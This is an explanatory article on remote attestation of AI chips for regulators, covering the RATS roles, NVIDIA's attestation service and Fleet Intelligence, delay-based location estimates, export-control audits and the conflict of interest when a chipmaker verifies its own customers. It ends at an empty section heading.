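# The chip manufacturer as endorser and verifier of AI chip attestations to regulators

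## Who vouches for what in remote attestation

In remote attestation, a computer or chip sends signed information about itself to a distant party, who then decides whether to trust the machine. A bank might use it to refuse connections from computers whose state it cannot check. In AI governance, the machine is an AI accelerator and the distant party is a regulator or a treaty body. AI accelerators are the chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models.

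Regulators have good reason to want such information. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK all rely on computing figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. The export controls assume that someone can trace a chip after its sale but provide no way to do so. Chips that signed reliable statements about themselves would give regulators some of the evidence they lack.

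Someone has to vouch for those statements, and today it is usually the company that sold the chip. That company certifies the chip's signature, publishes the values for comparison and runs the service that compares them. How far a regulator can rely on the company depends on what each of these jobs allows it to do.

### Keys, certificates and measurements

A signing key pair consists of a private key and a matching public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but not who the holder is or whether the message is true.

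A certificate is a small file, signed by a certification authority, that ties a public key to a named subject (Cooper, 2008, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*). Checking that signature requires the authority's own public key, which may come in another certificate signed by another authority, and so on up a chain. The chain ends at a root certificate, which its owner signs with its own key. Anyone can make a root certificate, so whoever checks the chain must decide beforehand which roots to accept and store them somewhere safe. For an accelerator, the chain typically runs from a device identity certificate, which covers the key in one chip, up to the manufacturer's root certificate.

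An authority can also revoke a certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires, for instance because the private key has leaked. The classic method is a signed list of revoked serial numbers, which the authority reissues every hour, day or week. Until the next list appears, people may keep accepting a revoked certificate. An online query service shortens this delay, but Cooper notes that the person checking must then trust the service, whereas a signed list can safely pass through untrusted servers.

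A firmware measurement is a digest, a short number that a chip computes from its own low-level software. Changing even one bit of the software changes the digest. The chip takes its measurements in stages as it starts. Code in read-only memory measures the next program before launching it, that program measures the one after, and each stage protects its record so that later stages cannot rewrite it. Nothing measures the first code, which forms the root of trust together with the hardware under it. One definition in *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes the root as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". A back door in the root may not show up in any measurement, because the root starts the measuring.

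### Roles and messages

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical specifications. In January 2023 it published *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document defines roles by the messages each one produces and uses. It is informational and sets no binding standard. Its five authors included employees of Intel and Huawei, both of which make chips.

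| Role | What its holder does | What its holder produces | Usual holder for an AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Makes signed statements about itself | Evidence | The GPU, or the server around it |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's signing key and hardware | Endorsements, such as a device identity certificate | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Publishes known-good measurements | Reference values | The manufacturer |
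| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for acceptable evidence | Appraisal policy | Whoever configures the verifier |
| Verifier | Compares evidence with endorsements, reference values and the policy | Attestation result | Often the manufacturer |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A decision | The regulator |

The relying party applies a policy of its own to the result, so a regulator may turn down a chip that the verifier passed.

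*Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) distinguishes endorsements, which describe a device's actual state, from reference values, which describe the state that someone wants to see. Evidence also describes the actual state, but the endorser covers the parts that the device cannot report on for itself, above all the root of trust. The appraisal policy governs how to match the actual state against the reference values. The document updates RFC 9334 and has been approved by the IETF's steering group, but it has not yet been published as an RFC.

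The policy also specifies who may vouch for what. A server can contain hardware, firmware and an operating system from different companies, each with its own endorser. A verifier that trusts the operating-system vendor's claims about the operating system has no reason to trust that vendor's claims about the hardware. Thaler and colleagues say this authority must come from the policy, because if the verifier took the endorser's name from the evidence, the device would be choosing who vouches for it.

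### Two routes to the relying party

Birkholz and colleagues describe two common patterns. In the passport pattern, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed attestation result, which it can present to one or more relying parties, much as a traveler shows a passport at a border. The regulator, as the relying party, never handles the evidence. If the verifier is offline, the attester cannot get a new result.

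In the background-check pattern, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier without reading it and receives the result directly from the verifier, much as an employer might check an applicant's references. This seems the better pattern for a regulator because the regulator receives the evidence and can keep a copy to submit to a different verifier later. In one variant, the relying party and the verifier run on the same machine, which makes the regulator its own verifier.

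### One GPU, from factory to regulator

Suppose a fictional chipmaker, Calder, sells a GPU to a data-center operator abroad. The regulator in that country keeps a register of large clusters and requires a license for any training run above a set amount of computing. The regulator uses the background-check pattern, with Calder's own service as the verifier.

In Calder's factory, the chip generates a key pair internally, and the private key never leaves the chip. Calder then signs a device identity certificate for the public key. A dishonest endorser could instead sign a certificate for a key held in an ordinary computer. That computer could then produce evidence for a nonexistent GPU that would pass every later signature check. An intruder could get such a certificate without Calder's knowledge by inserting their own public key on the production line. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues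 want a protected chain of custody even for public keys, which are not secret.

Calder also acts as the reference value provider, publishing the digest of each firmware release. If dishonest, it could publish the digest of a release with a hidden function, such as one that under-reports how much work the chip has done. The GPU's firmware report would be accurate and match the published digest, so the check would pass. Calder could also leave a sound release off the list, and honest operators running that release would fail the check.

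To get evidence, the regulator obtains a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use, from the verifier and sends it to the GPU, which signs the nonce together with its measurements. The signature must therefore be newer than the nonce, but the measurements may be much older, since the GPU could have taken them when it last started.

A chip has no motives, but the operator who owns it does. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, points out that most internet security assumes honest machines at each end and an attacker on the network between them, whereas in attestation the attacker may have the machine itself in hand and may extract its keys. Sardar's draft describes several attacks:

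- Replay: the attacker presents old evidence from the same device, from before its state changed.
- Relay: the attacker passes the challenge to another, genuine device and presents the answer as its own.
- Diversion: the attacker, who has obtained the attestation key of some machine anywhere in the world, redirects to it a connection meant for a sound one.

A fresh nonce stops simple replay, but relay and diversion are harder to rule out. Formal analysis found relay flaws in several production systems and diversion flaws where the evidence lacked a unique hardware identifier. The operator may be able to use a simpler method. If it has secretly moved the GPU to an unregistered site, it can forward the challenge there, and the GPU will return genuine evidence, because an ordinary signature does not depend on the chip's location.

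The verifier also needs up-to-date endorsements, which may reach it through an intermediary. Calder might vouch for a firmware measurement, then declare it untrustworthy after someone finds a flaw. Thaler and colleagues warn that the intermediary can pass on the old statement and withhold the new one. An expiry date does not prevent this, since the old statement may not have expired. The verifier needs either a trusted source for the current endorsements or a separate way to learn of withdrawals.

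The verifier checks the certificate chain up to Calder's root, looks for revocations, checks the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements, applies the policy and signs a result. A dishonest verifier can skip these checks and sign a "pass" for a chip it never examined, or a "fail" for a customer with whom it is in dispute. The regulator sees only a valid signature either way. A dishonest verifier can also disclose what the evidence reveals about the operator's machines. Even if the verifier is honest, a dishonest verifier owner can compromise the result by setting a policy that accepts firmware with known vulnerabilities.

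The regulator, the last party in the chain, can also misbehave. Its officials could accept a failing result from a favored company, or demand evidence as a pretext for mapping a foreign firm's hardware.

### When one company holds several roles

Calder was endorser, reference value provider, verifier and verifier owner at once. RFC 9334 permits any combination of roles and entities, and one of its examples is a single entity that acts as both endorser and reference value provider. The messages may then merge as well, so that reference values arrive inside an endorsement. Birkholz and colleagues caution that implementers should check that the security properties they assumed "still hold despite the lack of separation" and that the combination brings in no new risk. They leave the method of checking out of scope because it depends on the use.

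RFC 9334 allows one party to fill several roles, which is a fair choice for a document that has to fit routers and phones as well as GPUs. A system can therefore conform whether Calder fills four roles or four unrelated parties do, so conformity doesn't show that an arrangement is sound.

In the RFC's trust model, a relying party expresses its trust in a verifier by storing the verifier's key, or the key of an authority above it. Birkholz and colleagues see an advantage in signed results because the relying party then needs a trust relationship with only one entity. This is convenient for a busy web server, but it concentrates all of a regulator's risk in the party that signs the results.

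The relying party can also require the verifier to act as an attester first and produce evidence about its own software. This guards against malware on the verifier but does little about a dishonest owner, and somebody still has to appraise the evidence. Sardar (2023), in *RFC Errata*, objected that if a second verifier appraises the first, the second needs appraising too, and so on without end. Sardar also objected that the RFC does not always make clear whether it means a role or the entity that fills it. The IETF lists the objection as reported and has neither accepted nor rejected it. In the 2026 draft, Sardar says that the verifier is part of what the relying party must trust in any case.

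The verifier trusts the endorser. If it stores Calder's root certificate, it trusts every device that Calder has certified or ever will. The RFC also allows it to store only the keys of individual devices, after checking with the endorser or analyzing the security of the device itself. Birkholz and colleagues add that owners often want to run their own endorser, covering only their own machines. The manufacturer's role as endorser is therefore more an industry habit than an architectural requirement. The IETF's draft of a related data format, *CoRIM* (2026), lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as typical endorsers.

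The operator must also trust the verifier to keep evidence confidential, because it can reveal firmware versions and other details useful to an attacker. Endorsers and reference value providers may want proof of the verifier's identity before sending it anything.

### Three questions that attestation can blur

Even if everyone in the chain is honest, an attestation result may establish less than a regulator supposes. It helps to keep three questions apart:

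1. The identity question: is the signing key in a genuine chip?
2. The firmware question: is the chip running the firmware that it should?
3. The compliance question: does the chip, or its use, comply with a rule?

A manufacturer's certificate establishes only a chip's identity, and only if the manufacturer certified honestly and nobody has since extracted the key. Calder signed the certificate before selling the chip, so the certificate cannot show what firmware the chip runs today. To check the firmware, the verifier needs fresh evidence from the chip and reference values to compare it with.

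An endorsement also doesn't establish compliance. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The enterprise wants to admit only laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer, so an endorsement is "not necessarily sufficient to authorize access". Similarly, Calder's GPU could be genuine and run the right firmware while being used for a training run ten times over the licensed limit.

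To answer the compliance question, a regulator would need more than facts about a chip's identity and firmware. For a limit on computing, the obvious need is a trustworthy count of the operations the chip has performed. Ansari says such metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to build it, with another four years for it to spread widely enough. NVIDIA's H100 GPU already has counters for this kind of activity, but they were designed for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. If a regulator used them anyway, its answer about compliance would depend on its answer about firmware.

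Another option is to certify the work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates that would attest that a given model came from specific code and data, or that a given output came from a specific model. Developers released a limited open-source version in 2023. A regulator would learn far more from such certificates than from a device identity certificate, but only about declared clusters.

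## How a chipmaker certifies and checks its own accelerators

NVIDIA, the leading supplier of AI accelerators, holds nearly all the roles that the fictional Calder held. It certifies the keys in its GPUs, publishes reference values for their firmware and runs a verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). It also runs Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that uses NRAS to check data-center GPUs every day. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require some foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence. One purpose is to support audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. The GPU signs some of the facts available for such an audit, NVIDIA estimates others, and the customer under audit supplies a few.

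### From the chip's key to NVIDIA's root

Each GPU signs its measurements with its own private key, and a chain of certificates links that key to a root that NVIDIA controls. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checks that the company's verifier performs. In version 2.0, one check is whether the chain belongs to the "NVIDIA PKI", the company's system of certification authorities. A chain from any other root fails, so NVIDIA is the only possible endorser for this verifier.

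It is less clear when NVIDIA certifies the key, but it presumably does so before delivery, as Calder did. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* starts with a finished GPU that can already produce evidence. In its May 2026 post introducing Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA describes the certificates as "on-device", and the operator installs only software. The certificate itself can't rule out the abuses possible at Calder's factory, such as certifying a key held in an ordinary computer.

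At least one certificate also contains a firmware identifier, or FWID, which NRAS checks against the GPU's report. The term comes from DICE, an industry standard under which a chip derives a new key from a permanent secret and a measurement of the firmware it is about to run, then certifies that key itself. If NVIDIA follows this pattern, the company signs once, at the factory, and the chip issues the last certificate in the chain. Altered firmware would then produce a different key and a certificate that reveals the change.

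A verifier must also check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of these certificates. NVIDIA runs a service for this based on the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the kind of online query that Cooper compared with signed revocation lists. The verifier sends a query about a certificate with a nonce, and the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" with the same nonce, so nobody can replay a "good" answer from before a revocation. *Architecture Overview* mentions only queries about the certificates that sign reference values, but the claims list has the same status fields for the certificates behind the GPU's own signature, so the service evidently covers both.

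NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which under the certificate standard is a suspension the issuer can reverse. NRAS then adds a warning to its result. The claims list does not specify whether the overall result is still a pass, which matters to a regulator whose software reads only the overall result.

In RFC 9334's terms, the status service is part of the endorser's role because it reports whether endorsements are still valid. A verifier that accepts a "good" response relies on NVIDIA both for the original certificate and for confirmation that NVIDIA has not revoked it.

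### Reference values and the comparison

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), signed files that each list the expected measurements for one software release. One manifest covers the GPU driver, which the host computer uses to control the GPU, and another covers the VBIOS, the card's startup firmware. NVIDIA generates the manifests as part of its VBIOS builds, so matching measurements show only that the GPU runs what NVIDIA built, including any hidden functions.

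A check through NRAS goes roughly as follows:

1. Software on the host, built with NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, gives the GPU a nonce and collects its signed report and certificates through the driver.
2. The software sends all of this to NRAS.
3. NRAS checks the certificate chain, queries the status service, and verifies the signature and the nonce.
4. NRAS fetches the manifests for the GPU's driver and VBIOS versions, then checks their signatures and certificates too.
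5. NRAS compares the GPU's measurements with those in the manifests. The two manifests may not both have an active value for the same measurement, so each measurement has only one reference.
6. NRAS signs a result and returns it.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS states that the service runs in an attested enclave, a protected area of a processor that can produce evidence about the code inside it. NRAS can therefore act as an attester too, which guards against intruders but not against a dishonest owner. According to the page's privacy notice, NVIDIA collects the IP address behind each request, along with the GPU's unique identity and certificates, and deletes the data when it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting.

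NVIDIA labels attestation using NRAS "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. It also supplies a verifier that customers can run on their own machines.

| NVIDIA component | Role in RFC 9334 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU | Attester | A signed report with measurements |
| NVIDIA's certification authorities | Endorser | Certificates for device keys |
| OCSP service | Endorser | The current status of certificates |
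| RIM Service | Reference value provider | Signed manifests |
| NRAS | Verifier | A signed token |
| NVIDIA, as operator of NRAS | Verifier owner | The rules for a pass |
| Attestation SDK | No role of its own | Transport for the evidence |
| The customer's software, or Fleet Intelligence | Relying party | A decision or a dashboard entry |

NVIDIA controls the rules inside NRAS, but customers can add their own. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line tool, the tool accepts a policy file for the relying party. A customer could use this file to reject a GPU whose driver is too old, for example.

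### What the token contains

NRAS returns its result as an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for signed statements about devices. The token has two layers. The top layer holds the overall result, the issuer, the nonce and a digest of the second layer, which is a separate set of detailed claims about the GPU. Anyone who has the detailed claims can recompute the digest to confirm that they belong to the token. Someone who keeps only the top layer knows that the GPU passed, but can't see which firmware it was running.

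These are the main claims in version 3.0 of the list:

| Claim | What it records |
|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the attestation as a whole succeeded |
| `ueid` | A unique identifier for the device |
| `hwmodel` | The GPU's hardware model |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Expiry date, validity and revocation status of the GPU's certificates |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | Whether the signature on the GPU's report is valid |
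| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | Whether the report contains the nonce from this request |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the manifests |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version`, `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | The software and firmware versions |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot, which restricts startup to approved firmware, is on |
| `dbgstat` | Whether the GPU's debugging functions are on |

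The device identifier matters most for a chip register, because it lets a regulator notice when two operators report the same GPU. The debugging claim is also useful, since debugging functions can let an operator bypass normal protections.

None of the listed claims covers the GPU's location, its owner or how much computing it has done, so a token is not enough to determine compliance.

Most of the claims are also NVIDIA's conclusions rather than data from the GPU. The GPU signs its measurements, and NRAS checks whether they match the reference values. A regulator with the GPU's original report could repeat the comparison later with different reference values, but a regulator with only the token has to accept NVIDIA's result. The token also now gives less detail about failures. In version 1.0, NRAS listed every mismatched measurement with its actual and expected values, whereas the version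 3.0 list allows only "success" or "fail".

### Fleet Intelligence

A token covers one GPU at one moment. Fleet Intelligence repeats the check across a fleet and combines the results with ordinary monitoring data. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server and enrolls it through an NVIDIA account. NVIDIA offers the service for free and markets it mainly as a way to find faults, wasted power and idle machines.

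The agent gathers two kinds of information. The first is telemetry, such as power use, temperature, utilization and errors. *Architecture*, a page in the agent's public code repository, describes how these readings pass from the GPU through the driver and NVIDIA's management software to the agent, all on the operator's own server. The agent can also write its data to a local file.

The second is evidence, the signed measurements that the agent obtains from the GPU with the Attestation SDK and sends to NRAS over a secure channel. NRAS returns a pass or fail to the Fleet Intelligence service, which shows it on the customer's dashboard. The checks run daily or on demand.

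The GPU's signed measurements deserve much more trust than the telemetry. An operator who alters a measurement invalidates the GPU's signature. NVIDIA describes no such protection for telemetry, and the operator has full administrative control of the server that collects it. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so operators can see exactly what it sends, but a dishonest operator can also build a version that sends something else. NVIDIA might infer tampering from implausible readings, but it could not check for it cryptographically.

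Daily checks also allow an operator who knows when the next one is due to restart a machine with an old firmware release that has a known flaw, use it for some hours, then restore the approved release. A regulator could make this riskier for the operator by asking for checks at random times.

Customers can produce fleet reports that include each GPU's current integrity status. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the inventory report downloads as a CSV file, which opens in any spreadsheet program. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change that period. An auditor who returns after two years might therefore find no data from the first year.

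Calder's regulator received results directly from the verifier. In Fleet Intelligence, the verifier, NRAS, reports to another NVIDIA service, so NVIDIA is also the first relying party. Everyone else sees what that service displays.

### Which GPUs can attest

According to NVIDIA's May 2026 post, Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The service also monitors Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100, but without attestation. NVIDIA's installation guide for the agent, *RPM Installation*, has the same restriction, which does not seem to have changed since the service was announced in November. The announcement did not mention chip generations, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reported the restriction that day, citing another outlet.

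Hopper GPUs can produce evidence, so the restriction comes from Fleet Intelligence. The claims list gives Hopper and the older Ampere as the architectures that pass NRAS's check, but it omits Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so that entry is probably out of date. According to the installation guide, Fleet Intelligence attests only machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, which protects data from the server's owner while the GPU works on it. Read literally, this also excludes a Blackwell GPU in that mode.

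An auditor may therefore find rows with very different backing in the same inventory report. A Blackwell GPU's row may rest on a signature that NVIDIA checked the same day, while an H100's row relies on what the operator's server reported. H100s are still valuable enough to smuggle, and a regulator that wants signed evidence about them has to get it outside Fleet Intelligence.

### Estimating location from delay

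Fleet Intelligence reportedly estimates a GPU's location from how long messages take to travel between the customer's system and NVIDIA's servers. While NVIDIA was developing the feature, The Decoder wrote that it does not use GPS and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and receives the answer *t* milliseconds later, the signal has covered the distance twice, so the responder is at most 100 × *t* kilometers away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 3 milliseconds, for example, the responder is within 300 kilometers. A GPU in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer. With several servers, the responder must be in the region within range of all of them.

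An operator can delay an answer and make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make the signal travel faster. This makes the method suitable for catching smugglers, who want a distant chip to look close.

Timing the response locates the GPU only if the GPU itself must respond. If the software agent responds instead, the timing locates the agent, and the operator could leave the agent running in Singapore while moving the GPU elsewhere. The Decoder reported that the feature uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions, which suggests that the GPU takes some part in the response. If so, the response time also includes the time the GPU needs to produce a signature, and each millisecond that NVIDIA can't account for adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

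Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this kind of method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That accuracy would require controlling the round-trip time to about a third of a millisecond, and it still wouldn't be enough to tell neighboring data centers apart. The method can't show who is renting the chip, either. Voltgrid also cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

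NVIDIA has described the tool's location function cautiously. While the tool was in development, the company told Tom's Hardware only that it would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory". In a post on the planned service, NVIDIA stated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This statement is compatible with software estimating a GPU's location from network delay. A year later, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) described the finished tool as combining telemetry with delay and other measurements to estimate location.

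The user guide describes a different kind of location, one that customers assign by sorting their machines into "compute zones". A zone can stand for a data center, a state or a country, and a new machine is unassigned until the customer picks one. If an auditor sees "Malaysia" listed as a machine's zone, that is the operator's own statement, and the auditor would need to know whether the report also contains NVIDIA's estimate.

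The GPU can sign a nonce, but NVIDIA's servers keep the time and NVIDIA calculates the estimate, so the GPU's signature would not cover even a good estimate. A regulator that wanted to check the estimate would need timing records from servers it trusts.

### The November 2026 requirement

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners (*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, NVIDIA extended the requirement to non-US neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. It announced the change amid scrutiny of its compliance with export controls and presented the tool as a defense against smuggling.

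NVIDIA said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small number next to the "hundreds of thousands" that the company said in May it runs in its own cloud service. NVIDIA didn't say how many of the 100,000 are Hopper GPUs, which the service monitors without attestation, so the figure doesn't show how many GPUs produce signed evidence. Voltgrid News pointed out that the announcement also didn't say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses.

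Some suppliers will adopt the tool willingly if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with business in Malaysia, said his firm would promise to use it if that helped win approval for GPUs there (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An operator whose supply depends on a clean report has a reason to keep its fleet in order, but also to alter the report to look compliant.

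### What reaches BIS

NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool with which customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, wrote that the records are used in those audits. Neither account mentions BIS receiving the GPU's signed measurements or the token from NRAS. The user guide says customers can download a report, so BIS most likely receives a report rather than the measurements or token.

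The facts that could appear in an audit differ in where they come from:

| Fact | Source | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which GPU it is | The GPU's key and NVIDIA's certificate | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Firmware measurements | The GPU's report | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Pass or fail | NRAS | No, this is NVIDIA's conclusion |
| Utilization, power, temperature and errors | Software on the operator's server | No |
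| Estimated location | NVIDIA, from network delay and other data | No |
| Compute zone | The customer | No |

The signatures in the top rows are of little use to BIS if it receives only a CSV file. Anyone can edit such a file, and nothing in the user guide suggests that it is signed. An operator that had moved 200 GPUs could leave them in the file, marked as passing. BIS could catch this by asking NVIDIA for the same records from its own servers, or by counting the machines on site. NVIDIA also says it will keep inspecting customer sites after shipment. Each of these checks could work, but if BIS used NVIDIA's records or inspections, it would be relying on NVIDIA's word rather than the chip's signature.

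Fleet Intelligence also has a programming interface that gives access to inventory, reports and alerts, according to NVIDIA's documentation. BIS could ask an operator for access and read the data directly, so the operator could not give it an edited file, but BIS would still be reading NVIDIA's conclusions. The announcement does not mention such access or say whether NVIDIA will share data with BIS outside audits.

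NVIDIA's existing tools would allow a stronger audit. According to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, its command-line tool can check evidence saved earlier to a file, if the person checking has the right nonce. BIS could choose a nonce, send it to an operator and require a signed report from every GPU in the inventory. Each report would be newer than the request, and the operator could not produce one for a GPU it no longer had unless it extracted the GPU's key or relayed the nonce to wherever the GPU had gone.

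### How other chipmakers divide the roles

Intel divides the roles differently, though for its server processors rather than AI accelerators. It runs a verifier, Trust Authority, as a cloud service. When Trust Authority launched, Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, of Intel and NVIDIA, listed the alternatives. A cloud provider can run a verifier for Intel's processors, some independent software companies offer one, and customers can build their own. Intel still certifies the keys, so it remains the endorser, but it is only one of several possible verifiers.

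For machines that combine Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs, this choice covers only the processor. Intel appraises the processor's evidence itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS. Trustee, an open-source verifier, does the same by default when set up according to NVIDIA's instructions. A regulator could therefore appoint a verifier with no ties to NVIDIA and still receive NVIDIA's judgment of the GPU.

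AMD also certifies a key in each of its server processors and lets others check the evidence. Who holds each role is much less clear for AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The designer is the natural endorser because it controls the chip until it leaves the factory, but that is an inference from general industry practice. Before relying on any of these accelerators, a regulator would need documentation of who certifies the keys, who publishes the reference values, and whether anyone outside the company can act as verifier.

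Google's position is unusual because it runs most of its TPUs in its own data centers. NVIDIA's certificates at least come from a different company than the operator being inspected. If Google certified its own TPUs and also ran the verifier, a regulator inspecting Google would rely on Google for every role except the regulator's.

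## The conflict of interest when the seller checks compliance

NVIDIA earns its money from the customers whose chips it checks, and it could lose a customer's next order after a bad result. Any manufacturer that verifies its own chips has the same problem. Ordinary business decisions affect what a regulator learns, and the manufacturer can make each of them in its own favor while signing only true statements. It may therefore not need to forge results, such as by signing a "pass" for a chip that nobody examined. Forgery is also risky, since a single leaked log could expose it.

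### Five decisions that need no forgery

| Decision | How leniency can pay | How strictness can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims exist | Customers face less scrutiny, and the company learns less that could make it liable | A location claim may persuade a government to keep a market open |
| Which firmware stays acceptable | Customers avoid downtime | Owners of older chips have to buy new ones |
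| When to revoke a certificate | The company avoids admitting a flaw and replacing chips | Used chips lose value and compete less with new ones |
| How to treat missing reports | Large customers avoid awkward questions | Resellers and rival cloud providers look suspicious |
| What to tell the regulator, and when | Sales continue until someone else finds the problem | Early disclosure earns the regulator's goodwill |

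US export law gives a company a reason to limit the claims its chips report. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to NVIDIA about chip diversion, the movement of chips to buyers or countries that export rules forbid. The letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites BIS guidance under which many duties depend on what an exporter knows about a product's destination. An exporter that proceeds despite unexplained warning signs risks being found to have had that knowledge, and deliberately ignoring the signs can increase the penalty.

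This guidance works less well against a company that never builds a way to find out where its chips are. Calder would have to act if its GPUs reported that one had moved to Shanghai, but without location reporting it gets no warning that it could be faulted for ignoring.

Firmware decisions are harder to judge from outside because opposite choices can both be reasonable. Suppose Calder finds a flaw in a firmware release that lets operators hide work from the chip's counters. It could remove the release from its reference values at once, and 40,000 GPUs would fail attestation until their owners updated them. Or it could give owners 90 days to update, during which a cheating operator could keep hiding work while the regulator still saw a "pass". Calder could also stop fixing the firmware of a five-year-old model and then reject its last, flawed release. If the law required a pass, the owners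 would have to replace working chips, and Calder could truthfully say that it had acted for security.

The seller has the most leeway in presenting results when reports are missing. Suppose a customer owns 10,000 Calder GPUs, of which 9,400 respond to the daily check and 9,390 pass. Calder could truthfully report either that 99.9% of responding GPUs passed or that it can't account for 600. Most of the unresponsive GPUs are probably in storage or under repair, so Calder has to decide how many days without a response should prompt a report. A one-day limit would send the regulator too many false alarms, while a 90-day limit would give a smuggler three months before the regulator was alerted.

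A manufacturer may be biased in both directions. It has reason to be lenient toward large customers who will buy again and strict toward people who compete with its new sales. The overall pass rate could look normal even if both biases were present, so to detect them a regulator would need to compare how long the manufacturer waited with each customer before reporting a silent chip or rejecting old firmware.

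### NVIDIA's statements about smuggling

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Warren's letter cites Bloomberg reports from May and November for his remarks. On the day of the November report, the Justice Department announced arrests over GPUs allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December it announced a case over $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, which builds servers with NVIDIA's chips, with conspiring to divert about $510 million worth of servers. Warren did not cite any charge against NVIDIA.

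NVIDIA also had doubts about one of its own customers, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang told senators that during inspections of Megaspeed's data centers, NVIDIA got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). An NVIDIA spokesperson called the decision to stop sales voluntary, because the government had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor formally told NVIDIA that sales to it needed a license. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators had asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records a month before the sales stopped.

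The unseen boxes were much like missing reports. NVIDIA took them seriously enough to give up a customer, yet five months later Huang still spoke of "no evidence". When Warren accused him of lying, Huang replied, "It was not a lie", saying he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He may well have been sincere, since a suspicion isn't proof. But a regulator needs to hear about the suspicion when it arises, while inspectors can still open the boxes. Huang didn't mention in his written statement whether NVIDIA told BIS about the boxes at the time.

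The company's position changed in December 2026. After an 11-hour closed interview on December 1, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had reached China. On December 3, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

NVIDIA maintains that it has complied with export law. Huang testified that he believes the company has never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he adds that smuggling is too complex for any one company to stop and promises to share information with the government. He said that NVIDIA sells to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centers and clouds, with "sources of leakages" along the way, according to a transcript published by Decoding Fox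 News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing*. He also had "great confidence" that NVIDIA's own customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

If chips mostly leak later in the supply chain, NVIDIA may have been unaware of many cases. That would clear it of bad faith, but it would also make the manufacturer's claim to have "no evidence" of leaks a weak assurance.

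### Whether tracking was feasible

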